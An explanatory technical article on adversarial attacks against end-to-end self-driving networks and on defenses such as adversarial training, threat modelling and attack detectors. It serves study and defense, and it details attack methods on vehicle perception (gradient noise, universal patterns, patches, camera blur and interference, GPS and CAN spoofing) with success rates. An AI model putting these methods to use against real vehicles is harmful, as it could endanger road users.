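# Adversarial training and robust optimization for end-to-end driving policies

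## Learned driving policies and adversarial perturbations

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that takes in sensor data, usually camera images, and outputs steering, speed or a planned path. Engineers train it as one system instead of writing separate programs for perception, prediction and control. As with image classifiers, a small, deliberately chosen change to the input, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the output badly wrong. Adversarial training, the best-known defense, trains the network on inputs altered in this way. It is based on robust optimization, which looks for the model that performs best in the worst case within a stated set of conditions, whereas ordinary training optimizes average performance. Other defenses train a driving agent by trial and error on falsified observations, or average a model's outputs over many noisy copies of its input (randomized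 smoothing).

### Three kinds of policy

The simplest driving policy maps a single image to a single steering command. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, a network that NVIDIA built for driving on public roads. The company's later paper, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), uses the name PilotNet for the same system. DAVE-2 takes an image from a front camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in meters. It uses 1/r because r is infinite on a straight road, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero from left turns to right turns. The network is small, with about 250,000 parameters, and is trained to minimize the squared difference between its command and a human driver's, a task called steering regression. After training on about 72 hours of recorded driving, the car steered itself roughly 98% of the time on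 a typical trip in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns between roads.

Human drivers rarely stray from the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of returning to it, and a network trained only on such recordings lets the car drift slowly off the road. The NVIDIA team therefore added shifted and rotated views to the training data, each labeled with the steering that would return the car to its place within two seconds.

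UniAD, a multi-module planner that Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, combines perception, prediction and planning in one network. It converts images from several cameras into a bird's-eye-view feature map. A tracking module uses this map to follow other road users, and a mapping module marks lanes, dividers and crossings. A motion module then forecasts several possible paths for each road user, and an occupancy module predicts which areas of ground will soon be occupied. The planner combines these outputs with a command (left, right or forward) to produce a series of future positions for the car. At run time, a final optimization step moves the path away from areas predicted to be occupied. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats UniAD as a conceptual turning point because its upstream modules learn to serve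 the final plan rather than being goals in themselves. Because the modules are connected, an error in any upstream module can affect the planned path.

*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) keeps this general plan but replaces the dense grids with a vectorized scene representation, in which each lane divider, road boundary or crossing is a chain of points and each road user's forecast movement is a set of arrows. This makes it easy to compute distances between the planned path and these objects, and the training loss uses those distances directly. The loss penalizes a path that comes too close to another road user (with thresholds of 1.5 m laterally and 3.0 m along the road), a path within 1 m of the road boundary, and a heading that differs from the direction of the nearest lane. These penalties apply only during training, so they do not correct a bad path while the car is driving.

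Some driving agents take a table of vehicle positions and speeds as input instead of camera images. In the open-source simulator highway-env, for example, the usual input is a short table with one row for each nearby vehicle, giving its position and speed along and across the road. The network picks one of a few actions: change lane to either side, speed up, slow down, or hold. It learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, without human demonstrations, from rewards for fast driving and penalties for crashes. This is not strictly end-to-end driving, since another system must produce the table. Researchers use such agents anyway because they take little compute to train and because perturbations of the table are easy to interpret. For example, a perturbation might make a car appear two meters further away than it is.

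### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to an input x to spoil the output. The attacker must keep the size of δ, commonly measured by the l-infinity or l2 norm, within a perturbation budget ε (epsilon). The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ, so bounding it limits the change to each pixel separately. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so bounding it limits the total change but lets the attacker spread that change across many pixels or concentrate it in a few.

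Suppose a camera stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. An l-infinity budget of 8 grey levels, which papers usually write as 8/255 or about 0.031, lets an attacker change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. A 128 by 128 color image has 49,152 such values, and the attacker may shift all of them at once. With values scaled from 0 to 1, shifting every value by the full 8 levels gives an l2 norm of about 7. An l2 budget of 0.82 on the same image is far tighter. It allows a change of less than one grey level if spread evenly over all the values, or up to 209 levels in a single value. Epsilon is therefore hard to interpret without the norm, the scale and the image size. For the agent with the table of vehicles, the budget is in meters and meters per second.

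An attack's strength depends on the attacker's knowledge of the model as well as on the perturbation budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how much the loss (the training measure of error) would change with a small change to each input value. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and either estimates gradients from the model's outputs or computes a perturbation on a substitute model and applies it to the target, where it may also work.

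Two white-box methods recur throughout the literature. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, credit the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) to Goodfellow and colleagues, and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) to Madry and colleagues, who refined an earlier iterative method by Kurakin and colleagues. FGSM takes one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(y, f_\theta(x))\big)$$

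Here f is the model with weights θ, y is the correct output and L is the loss. Each pixel has its own cap under the l-infinity norm, so if the loss were a straight slope, the most harmful move would be to push every pixel to its cap in whichever direction raises the loss. FGSM does exactly that. Real loss surfaces bend, however, and one long step can overshoot. PGD takes many short steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result back into the budget (the operation Π):

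$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(y, f_\theta(x^{t}))\big)\Big)$$

PGD usually finds worse perturbations than FGSM, at the price of one pass forward and back through the network for every step.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that search. With E standing for the average over all training examples (x, y), the objective that Zhang and colleagues give amounts to

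$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(y, f_\theta(x + \delta)\big) \Big]$$

The inner maximization holds the weights fixed and searches, for each example, for the perturbation within the budget that increases the loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples. This changes which perturbations are worst, so the search starts again on the next batch. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

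Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. PGD finds a bad perturbation but does not prove that no worse one exists, so a model trained this way has only been shown to withstand the attacks its developers tried. The objective also keeps the label y unchanged, because a faint pattern on the camera image does not alter the road. Perturbing the table of vehicles does not alter the road either, but the agent cannot tell a falsified gap of 20 meters from a real one. Training it on falsified gaps therefore also changes how it responds to real ones, which is bound to worsen its driving in ordinary traffic.

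### Why a steering error is not a wrong label

In 2019, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues published *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, which was, to their knowledge, the first demonstration of attacks on steering networks. They used 33,608 images from a public steering contest run by the online school Udacity, and assumed a white-box attacker who had broken into the car's electronics and could alter the camera image before it reached the network.

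Success is harder to define for an attack on a steering network than for one on an image classifier, because a steering network outputs a number that every perturbation changes a little. One study divided the steering angles into three classes (left, straight and right) and counted an attack as successful when it forced the class the attacker chose. For the smaller of its two networks, a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.82 was enough for every test image. The larger network, which had the same layer counts as DAVE-2 but 467 million parameters, required a norm of 121. Spread evenly over a 128 by 128 pixel image, that is about 139 grey levels per pixel value, which is a large change.

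The classes also obscure the size of steering changes. The dataset had divided the angles by 25, so the class threshold of 0.15 corresponded to 3.75 degrees. A change from 3.5 degrees left to 3.5 degrees right would stay in the "straight" class, while a change from 3.7 to 3.8 degrees would count as a successful attack.

In their other attack, Chernikova and colleagues left the steering angle continuous and maximized the squared error, with a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Over 100 images, the median attack multiplied the squared error by 2.4, one attack in ten multiplied it by more than 20, and the worst multiplied it by 69. A 69-fold increase in squared error is about an eightfold increase in angle error, and the unattacked errors were tiny. In the example they print, the predicted angle moves from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees.

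The effect of a two-degree error depends on what happens next, so it cannot be judged from single images. Suppose a car should go straight at 15 m/s and an attack gives it a constant curvature of 0.001 per meter, a turning radius of one kilometer. After three seconds the car is about one meter to the side. Errors of the same size that alternate between left and right would nearly cancel, although the mean squared error would be identical. Once the car is off-center, the camera also captures views that are scarce in the training data, and the policy may steer worse on them even after the attack has stopped. This feedback does not occur in image classification, where a mistake on one picture does not change the next picture.

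### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

Open-loop evaluation runs the policy on recorded data and compares its outputs with what the human driver did, without letting the policy control the car. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives the car, usually in a simulator, so its errors affect what it sees next. An early closed-loop simulator, built for DAVE-2, warped recorded video to show what the camera would have seen from wherever the network had steered the car. It counted a human intervention whenever the car was more than one meter from the lane center.

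The standard open-loop measure for planners is the average L2 error, the mean distance in meters between the planned path and the human's recorded path over three seconds. (This L2 is a distance on the road, unrelated to the l2 norm of a perturbation.) The usual dataset is nuScenes, with 1,000 recorded scenes of about 20 seconds each. On it, Hu and colleagues reported an error of 1.03 m for UniAD, with collisions on 0.31% of planned paths, and Jiang and colleagues reported 0.72 m for VAD, which they presented as a 30% improvement. But *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that UniAD and VAD use different protocols to compute the error.

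Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, scored the released models with one shared implementation, and the order reversed, with UniAD at 0.66 m and VAD at 0.72 m. Two simple baselines also cast doubt on the measure. A rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed scored 0.83 m, and a small network given the car's own motion and a driving command, but no images, scored 0.35 m. About 74% of nuScenes is straight driving, which explains much of why these baselines score so well.

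Li and colleagues tested a version of VAD whose planner also receives the car's own speed. When they replaced all its camera images with blanks, perception collapsed but the planned paths hardly changed. Such a planner would look very robust to camera attacks in an open-loop test because it makes little use of the cameras.

Closed-loop tests mostly run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of a route that the car completes by a penalty factor for each infraction, then averages over routes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. Because the factors multiply, scores tend to be lower on long routes. VAD scored 64.29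 on the short routes of one CARLA town and 30.31 on the long ones. *SimLingo* (2025) points out that on a long route a car can score higher by stopping early. A car that stops after 80% of the route with no infractions scores 80, while one that finishes but hits a pedestrian scores 50.

The success rate is stricter than the driving score. On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 220 short routes, it is the share of routes that the car finishes without a traffic violation. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) specifies that the car must also finish within the allotted time. One model in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) has a driving score of 86.97 and a success rate of 71.97%. An attack that caused one red-light violation on every route would reduce an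 otherwise flawless driver's driving score to 70 and its success rate to zero. Driving scores are not always comparable, because the CARLA protocol penalizes slow driving within the score, while the Bench2Drive protocol reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit, so the same model scores higher under Bench2Drive.

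## Deciding which attacks to defend against

A defense against one kind of attack often does little against another, so a developer has to choose a threat model before choosing a defense. A threat model states what the attacker can change, by how much, and what they know about the policy. Adversarial training prepares a network for perturbations within the budget used in training and gives no reason to expect resistance to others. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* and similarly concluded that a model trained on known kinds of adversarial patch can still fail on a new kind.

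### Seven threat models

| Threat | What the attacker controls | What they must know | How a real attacker could get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-frame pixel noise | Every pixel of one or more cameras, with a new small change for each frame | The policy's weights, or a similar model on which to compute the noise | Break into the link or computer between camera and policy, and compute fast enough to keep up with the car |
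| Universal perturbation | One small pattern, the same in every frame | The weights or a similar model, plus example images | Break into the same link, with a pattern prepared in advance |
| Printed patch or object | The look of a small area of the scene, with no limit on how strongly its colors change | The weights or a similar model, and roughly how the camera will see the patch | Put a sticker on a vehicle, sign or billboard, without touching the car |
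| Interference with the camera | The quality of the whole image (blur, colored strips), with little say over single pixels | The type of camera, and nothing about the policy | Direct sound or electromagnetic interference at the car from nearby |
| Altered vehicle-state inputs | Numbers such as speed, position or the table of nearby vehicles | Which signals the policy reads | Forge GPS signals, or send false messages on the CAN bus, the network that links a car's components |
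| Noise inside the network | The features that one module passes to the next | The full weights and the running software | Take over the driving computer itself |
| Behavior of other drivers | The movements of another road user, while every sensor reading stays correct | How the policy tends to react in traffic | Drive near the car |

A policy that withstands the worst per-frame noise within a budget also withstands the worst universal perturbation within that budget, because an attacker who can choose new noise for every frame can also reuse the same noise. Withstanding universal perturbations does not guarantee withstanding per-frame noise. Neither kind of robustness covers a printed patch, because a patch can change its pixels by up to 255 grey levels, far beyond an l-infinity budget of 8.

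The small budget for pixel noise is a questionable assumption. Attack papers usually justify it by stealth, arguing that a person looking at the image should not notice the noise. But nobody watches the camera feed of an automated car as it drives, and an intruder who controls the feed could replace the picture entirely. No policy that relies on that camera could withstand this, because the feed would contain no information about the road. The small budget makes more sense as a test of stability, because the noise doesn't change the road and so should barely change the policy's output.

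Noise inside the network is the least realistic of the seven attacks, because anyone who could rewrite the features passing between modules could write a steering command instead. Researchers use this kind of noise mainly for training and testing.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues consider industry practice fairly mature against GPS spoofing and false CAN messages, and they see the growing reliance on cameras as the newer problem. An aggressive driver cutting in differs from these attacks because the sensor readings are accurate, so there is no corrupted input to clean up. The table leaves out attacks on training data and model updates, which can introduce a fault before the car is on the road. The driving-policy defenses described below generally assume clean training data.

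### Small changes to the camera image

In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single pattern can replace new noise for each frame. They took 14 short clips of city driving, seven simulated and seven real, with 15 to 66 frames each. For each clip, they used the model's weights to compute one pattern to both steer the car right and raise its speed. The l-infinity budget was 2 grey levels out of 255 for the simulated clips and 5 for the real ones.

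The attack on the simulated clips targeted CILRS and CILR, two networks that imitate an expert driver in CARLA. It changed the steering output by 29.2 degrees on average for CILRS and 25.6 degrees for CILR, and raised the speed output by 22.3 and 19.6 km/h. For CILRS, the steering shifted by more than 3.5 degrees in 96.3% of frames and by more than 28 degrees in 45.4%. FGSM, with the same budget and a separate perturbation for every frame, changed the steering output of CILRS by only 1 degree, so a developer who tested with FGSM alone would have thought the network safe.

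These patterns are called "universal", but the team measured the errors on the same frames it used to compute each pattern. The results therefore apply to an attacker who already has a recording of the scene or one very like it. The tests were also open-loop, so the policies never controlled a car. Still, the pattern pushes the steering the same way on nearly every frame, so it would probably cause real trouble in closed loop.

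On the real clips, UniAda changed the steering of a third network, MotionTransformer, by only 3.54 degrees and its speed by 11.0 km/h. This may be due more to the set-up than to robustness, because MotionTransformer also takes in optical flow images, which show how things move between frames, and the attack did not alter those. Software normally computes optical flow from the camera frames, so a real attacker would probably disturb both.

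*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that the attacker has all the weights. Its grey-box attacker can compute gradients through the policy's Transformer backbone, which extracts features from the image, but cannot see the layers that turn those features into a path. An attacker could have this access if a company built its policy on a public vision model and changed that model little. The paper also reports that the altered images carry over to other policies with Transformer backbones, which would further reduce the access an attacker needs.

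They tested two policies on frames recorded in CARLA: TransFuser, which combines camera and lidar, and SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model. They counted an attack as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. The attack succeeded on 88% of frames for TransFuser in ordinary traffic and 87% for SimLingo in daylight. The images looked natural, and scored 0.88 for TransFuser and 0.96 for SimLingo on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical. One competing attack had a higher success rate against TransFuser, 97%, but its images scored only about 0.2.

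The budget of 0.03 in this study limits changes to the internal code of an image generator, which then draws a new picture. It implies no particular limit on the change to any pixel, so it isn't comparable to the 8/255 (0.031) budget of ordinary pixel attacks. A policy trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 8/255 may therefore not withstand these images.

Generating one image took about 6.7 seconds on a high-end graphics card, and a car at 15 m/s travels about 100 meters in that time. This attacker could not yet generate a new image for each frame as the car moves. Relying on that delay for defense would be unwise because simpler gradient attacks are much faster and hardware improves.

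### Planners that choose among candidate paths

Many recent planners choose a path from a fixed set of candidates instead of computing one directly. They score each candidate using the camera features and drive the one with the highest score. DiffusionDrive starts with a small set of typical paths, which a diffusion model adjusts in two steps before scoring. The GTRS planners use larger sets, with 4,096 paths for GTRS-DP, 8,192 for GTRS-Aug and 16,384 for GTRS-Dense.

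A small change in the features usually moves the output of a steering regression model only a little, but it can make a planner that picks the highest-scoring path switch to a completely different one. Suppose a safe path scores 0.71 and a path into the next lane scores 0.70. The planner drives the safe path, but any perturbation that lowers that path's score relative to the other by more than 0.01 makes it change lanes.

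In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked all four planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded driving in which other road users do not react to the car. The attacker knew the planners' weights and could change only the front camera image, by at most 8/255 per pixel value. Their attack, DERAIL, searches for perturbations that make the planned path run ahead regardless of traffic, drift sideways or brake abruptly. They compared it with ordinary PGD, which only raises the planner's training loss. They also tested a version of DERAIL that digitally pastes the same patch onto nearby vehicles in every scene, covering half of the box around each vehicle. The table gives the percentage of scenes with an at-fault collision. The pixel and patch tests have separate baselines.

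| Planner | No noise | PGD | DERAIL noise | No patch | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 9.1 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 29.8 | 50.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 30.7 | 45.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 8.0 | 25.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

PGD and DERAIL noise had the same budget and the same access to the weights, so the gap between them comes from the attacker's objective. PGD appears to have no effect on GTRS-Dense, which also scores each path for collision risk and other safety criteria. Its collision rate under PGD is 8.0%, but it collides in a quarter of the scenes when the attacker looks for dangerous paths. An attack that only distorted the image features had even less effect on DiffusionDrive than PGD did, leaving its collision rate at 1.0%.

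The ranking of the planners also depends on the type of attack. GTRS-DP has the most collisions under pixel noise but is nearly unaffected by the patch, while DiffusionDrive has the most collisions under the patch. Robustness to pixel noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to patches. The patch was never printed, and a real sticker would have to work despite changing light, dirt and the limits of a printer, so the patch figures may be too high for the physical world. However, a stronger patch may also exist.

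Bouzidi and colleagues also varied the noise budget for attacks on GTRS-Aug, using a smaller set of scenes. The policy collided in 11% of cases without an attack, 30% at 2/255, 51% at 8/255 and 54% at both 16/255 and 32/255. Since a quarter of the usual budget causes much of the increase in collisions, a defense that works only at 2/255 would still be worth having.

They suggest placing a safety filter between the scores and the car's controls, which none of the four planners has. A filter that relies on lidar or radar would be harder to fool through the camera. The safety scores in GTRS-Dense come from the same camera features that the attacker has corrupted, and they did not prevent the collisions.

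### Interference with the camera

Some attacks require no knowledge of the policy. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra et al., 2026) tests three of them in closed loop in CARLA against TransFuser and InterFuser, which both combine cameras with other sensors. The first simulates sound that disturbs a camera's image stabilizer and blurs the picture. The second simulates electromagnetic interference that leaves colored strips across the picture. The third inserts faint ghost objects, limited to 4 or 8 grey levels, that flood object detectors with false detections. The attacker cannot query the policy and attacks only the cameras.

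Blur did the most harm. TransFuser's driving score was 100 without an attack. It fell to 0.13 with blur on every frame, 18 with blur on every fourth frame and 36 with blur on every eleventh, which is about twice a second. InterFuser's score fell from 74 to 1.5, 26 and 70 under the same attacks. Sahu and colleagues credit its smaller losses to a safety controller that limits its actions. But the controller did not protect the car under continuous blur, and its caution made InterFuser so slow that it ran out of time even without an attack, which is why its score there was only 74.

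All of these scores come from one 1,130-meter route, and the scores for the other two attacks are erratic. The weakest electromagnetic interference, applied to every fourth frame, cut TransFuser's score to 13, while the strongest, applied equally often, left it at 100. InterFuser scored 100 in several attacked runs, higher than it did with no attack. A single chance collision can explain many of these differences, but the collapse under continuous blur is too large for that. TransFuser's score also fell steadily as the blurred frames became more frequent.

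Blur this strong changes some pixels by far more than a few grey levels, so adversarial training limited to such small changes is not aimed at it. The attacker also cannot tune individual pixels. Adding ordinary blurred images to the training data is therefore a more natural place to start.

Sahu and colleagues propose detecting attacks instead. Their detector, also called AD², compares the overlapping views of the left, center and right cameras, and compares each frame with the one before. It labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks. It has only 1.1 million parameters, takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision, and labeled all 4,450 test samples correctly. However, the team trained it on labeled examples of the same three attacks, taken from another route, so the perfect score is little evidence that it would detect an attack it has never seen. A method trained only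 on normal images caught all of the blur but none of the ghost objects.

The test also assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack, designed to evade the detector, would require sound or electromagnetic patterns too precise to produce amid background noise. This is plausible for blur and interference but not for ghost objects, because that attacker already edits pixels directly and could shape the edits to fool the detector too. The team also leaves open what the car should do after an alarm, mentioning a safe stop or a backup controller. A safe stop would let anyone who can trigger the alarm stop the car.

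### What else a defense must satisfy

A defense must do more than withstand the chosen attack. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues set out four requirements for defenses in autonomous systems, which must work in real time, adapt to new attacks without complete retraining, give outputs that a human operator can understand, and run on limited onboard hardware. They rate adversarial training high on the first, because the trained network runs as fast as before, and low on the other three, partly because training takes so much computation. They rate certified defenses, which include randomized smoothing, low on adaptability and high on interpretability, because it is clear exactly what a proof covers. They rate detectors moderate or high on all four.

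These ratings are expert judgments. None of the four requirements covers how well the car drives when nobody is attacking it, so InterFuser's slow driving would not count against its safety controller.

The authors also average the ratings into a score out of 5, which can hide the threat model entirely. PatchCleanser, a defense with a proof against patches, scores 4.5, but the proof covers patches of up to 2% of the image, and the tests were on image classification. The patch in *Off the Rails* would exceed the 2% limit on any vehicle whose bounding box fills more than 4% of the image, which is common for a car directly ahead.

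Adaptability conflicts with fixing any threat model, because developers cannot list attacks that do not exist yet. Developers can still state which attacks the trained policy should withstand and which it is not meant to handle, so that other parts of the vehicle can deal with the rest.

### Writing the threat model down

Five questions settle most of it:

- Which norm limits the change? An l-infinity limit suits faint noise over the whole image. A patch needs a limit on area instead.
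- In what unit, and at what stage? Software often crops, shrinks and rescales an image before the network receives it, so the developer has to say which version the budget applies to.
- Can the attacker change the perturbation from frame to frame, or must one pattern last for the whole drive?
- What does the attacker know: the weights, part of them, a similar model or nothing? Do they know about the defense?
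- What is the attacker trying to cause? The answer might be a collision, a departure from the lane or a needless stop, and it decides both the attack to train against and the score to report.

For example, an operator runs a shuttle on a fixed route at 8 m/s, steered by a PilotNet-style network with one front camera, and worries that someone could break into the link that carries the video. The operator defends against l-infinity perturbations of up to 8 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale, applied to the camera image before any cropping or resizing. The attacker may choose new noise for every frame, which also covers a universal perturbation of the same size. The operator assumes that the attacker knows the weights and the defense, since a determined person could buy or steal a similar shuttle and take it apart.

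The attacker succeeds if the shuttle is more than one meter from the lane center within three seconds. At 8 m/s the shuttle covers 24 meters in that time, so on a straight road the attack must sustain a curvature error of about 0.0035 per meter, a turning radius of roughly 290 meters. An error of 0.001 per meter over the same three seconds would move the shuttle less than 30 centimeters. The operator can therefore tolerate small steering errors that would matter on a faster road, but needs closed-loop tests to see whether larger ones persist. Patches, blur, false speed readings and other drivers are outside this threat model. The operator could address them with blurred training images, a check of the speed reading against the wheel sensors, and emergency braking that uses radar.

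## Adversarial training of steering networks

The shuttle operator now knows which attacks the steering network has to withstand and can train for them with the min-max objective. Several practical choices remain, and making them carelessly can produce a network that resists only weak attacks.

### The procedure

The attack inside the training loop can increase either the error against the human's command or the change from the network's own output on the clean image. Before any perturbation, the change from the clean output is zero, and so is the gradient of its square, so an FGSM step leaves the image unchanged and PGD has to start from a random point within the budget. Using the error against the human's command avoids this problem, but its gradient pushes the steering further in whichever direction the network already errs. If the network steers slightly too far left on some image, the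 attack increases the error to the left and may miss a much bigger one to the right. A developer can run the attack once in each direction and keep the worse result, which doubles the attack's computation.

The perturbation budget used in training normally matches the threat model, in this case 8 grey levels on the camera image before cropping and resizing. The training code therefore has to compute gradients through the cropping and resizing steps. Otherwise it perturbs the small image that the network receives instead of the camera image that the attacker can alter.

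FGSM generates perturbed images with little compute. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) attributes its success to the near-linearity of deep networks, in which many small changes in the same direction add up to a large one. Driving networks aren't always linear enough for this to work. In tests of their UniAda attack, Zhang and colleagues also used FGSM to try to make MotionTransformer speed up, but the model slowed down on three of the seven real clips. Training on FGSM images alone would prepare a network for perturbations that sometimes push its output in the opposite direction from the one intended. PGD is the usual choice for this reason. *DARD* (2025), a paper on robustness distillation, credits PGD's repeated steps with searching more of the perturbation space and keeping the network from overfitting to one kind of pattern.

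Most developers also keep some clean images in the loss. With J for the loss on one image, the mixed objective is

$$J_{mix} = \alpha\, J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J(\theta, x^{adv}, y)$$

The same paper traces this formula to Goodfellow and colleagues and gives 0.5 as the usual value of α. Setting α to zero gives the pure min-max objective.

Retraining then generates new perturbations for each batch. The training set should keep the shifted and rotated views that NVIDIA added to its data, and the code should perturb them too, because a car under attack is likely to drift off-center, where its camera will capture such views.

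The last choice is which checkpoint (saved version of the network) to use, and the one with the lowest clean error is probably not the most robust. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026), a neural network learned to predict the fuel economy of cars from a small public dataset. As its training error approached zero, its error on clean test data rose slightly at most, while its error on attacked data rose much more. The attacked error reached its minimum considerably earlier in training than the clean error. Camera images differ greatly from a table of car data, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but checking for it takes little compute. The operator should measure both errors at every checkpoint, using drives the network has never seen, since neighboring frames of one drive are nearly identical. The validation attack should also be stronger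 than the training attack, with more steps and several random starts.

### A linear example

A linear model is simple enough to solve exactly, and it shows why adversarial training can make a policy steer too little even when nobody is attacking it. Let the steering command be f(x) = w·x, a weighted sum of the pixel values, and let the correct command be y. A perturbation δ changes the command by w·δ. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the largest possible change comes from shifting every pixel by the full ε in the direction that its weight favors, which adds up to ε times the l1 norm of w (the sum of the absolute weights). The attacker picks the sign that makes the existing error larger, so

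$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big(w\cdot(x+\delta) - y\big)^2 = \big(|w\cdot x - y| + \epsilon \|w\|_1\big)^2$$

For linear regression in general, *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) gives the penalty as the dual of the attacker's norm. The dual is the l1 norm for an l-infinity budget and the l2 norm for an l2 budget.

Now suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that every pixel differs from mid-grey by the same faint signal s, which is also the correct command. The sign of s gives the direction of the bend. Its size is 0.005 on half of the images and 0.02 on the other half, or about 1.3 and 5.1 grey levels. Without an attacker, any weights that sum to one give the correct command.

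Call the sum of the weights a. The command is then a times s, so a is the fraction of the correct steering that the policy delivers. Negative weights would only raise the l1 norm, so the best weights are all positive and their l1 norm is a as well. For a between 0 and 1, the worst-case loss on an image is

$$\big((1-a)|s| + \epsilon a\big)^2 = \big(|s| + a(\epsilon - |s|)\big)^2$$

Averaging over the two signal sizes and setting the derivative to zero gives

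$$a^* = \frac{\sum |s|\,(|s|-\epsilon)}{\sum (|s|-\epsilon)^2}$$

With ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157, the numerator is 0.0000863 − 0.0000534 = 0.0000328 (from unrounded values) and the denominator is 0.0000186 + 0.0001142 = 0.0001328. This gives a* ≈ 0.247, so the most robust linear policy steers about a quarter of the correct amount. If the command is 1/r, as in DAVE-2, the policy steers for a radius of about 200 meters on a bend with a radius of 50 meters, and the car runs wide.

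The table compares four values of a, including the optimum for the mixed loss with α = 0.5. Errors are average squared errors in units of 0.0001.

| Policy | a | Error under the worst attack | Error with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steering | 1 | 2.46 | 0 |
| Best for the mixed loss | 0.82 | 2.30 | 0.07 |
| Best for the worst case | 0.25 | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Always straight ahead | 0 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

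The worst-case optimum reduces the attacked error by only 15% compared with correct steering, and it is only 2% better than a policy that ignores the road. The mixed loss is a much better tradeoff because it achieves about two fifths of the possible gain while reducing steering by 18% instead of 75%.

The under-steering comes from the gentle bends, where the signal is 0.005 and the attacker can shift each pixel by 0.0157, enough to make a left bend look like a right one. Any weight on the pixels does more harm than good on those images. On the sharp bends the signal is larger than this shift, so the weight still helps, and a* is a compromise between the two cases. Adding more pixels would not help, since the attacker can shift those too.

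How much clean error the defense adds also depends sharply on the perturbation budget. At 2 grey levels (2/255), the best robust policy steers perfectly (a* = 1), so the defense adds no clean error. The optimal a* starts to fall at 3.2 grey levels, the average size of the signal, and reaches zero at 4.3. With the shuttle's budget of 8 grey levels, the best robust policy in this example always drives straight ahead.

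Fresh lane markings differ from the asphalt by far more than 8 grey levels, and a deep network can learn to rely on them. The example therefore applies better to faint cues, such as worn markings, distant bends or a road at dusk. In these cases, adversarial training may teach the network to ignore useful information. The average error can hide this problem because most driving is nearly straight. A more direct check is to plot the network's steering commands on clean images against the human's and compare the slope with that of an ordinarily trained network. A lower slope means adversarial training has made the car under-steer.

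### Five attacks and four defenses

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of defenses for steering regression in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*. They trained three networks on 33,805 road images from the Udacity contest: Epoch, which had done well in the contest, a version of DAVE-2, and VGG16, a large image classifier adapted to output a steering angle. The angles ranged from −1 to 1. On 5,614 test images, the networks had root mean squared errors (RMSE) between 0.091 and 0.106, compared with 0.207 for a rule that always outputs zero.

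An attack succeeded if it changed the predicted angle by more than 0.3, a demanding threshold of about three times the networks' ordinary error. This equals 7.5 degrees if the team scaled the angles as Chernikova and colleagues did.

The study tested five attacks. IT-FGSM takes five small gradient steps toward a chosen wrong steering angle. Opt uses a general-purpose optimizer to find a small perturbation that shifts the angle, and AdvGAN trains a second network to generate perturbations. Opt_uni and AdvGAN_uni are variants that produce a single perturbation for all images. When the attacker had full access to the steering networks, IT-FGSM succeeded 36% of the time on average, and the other four succeeded about 98% of the time.

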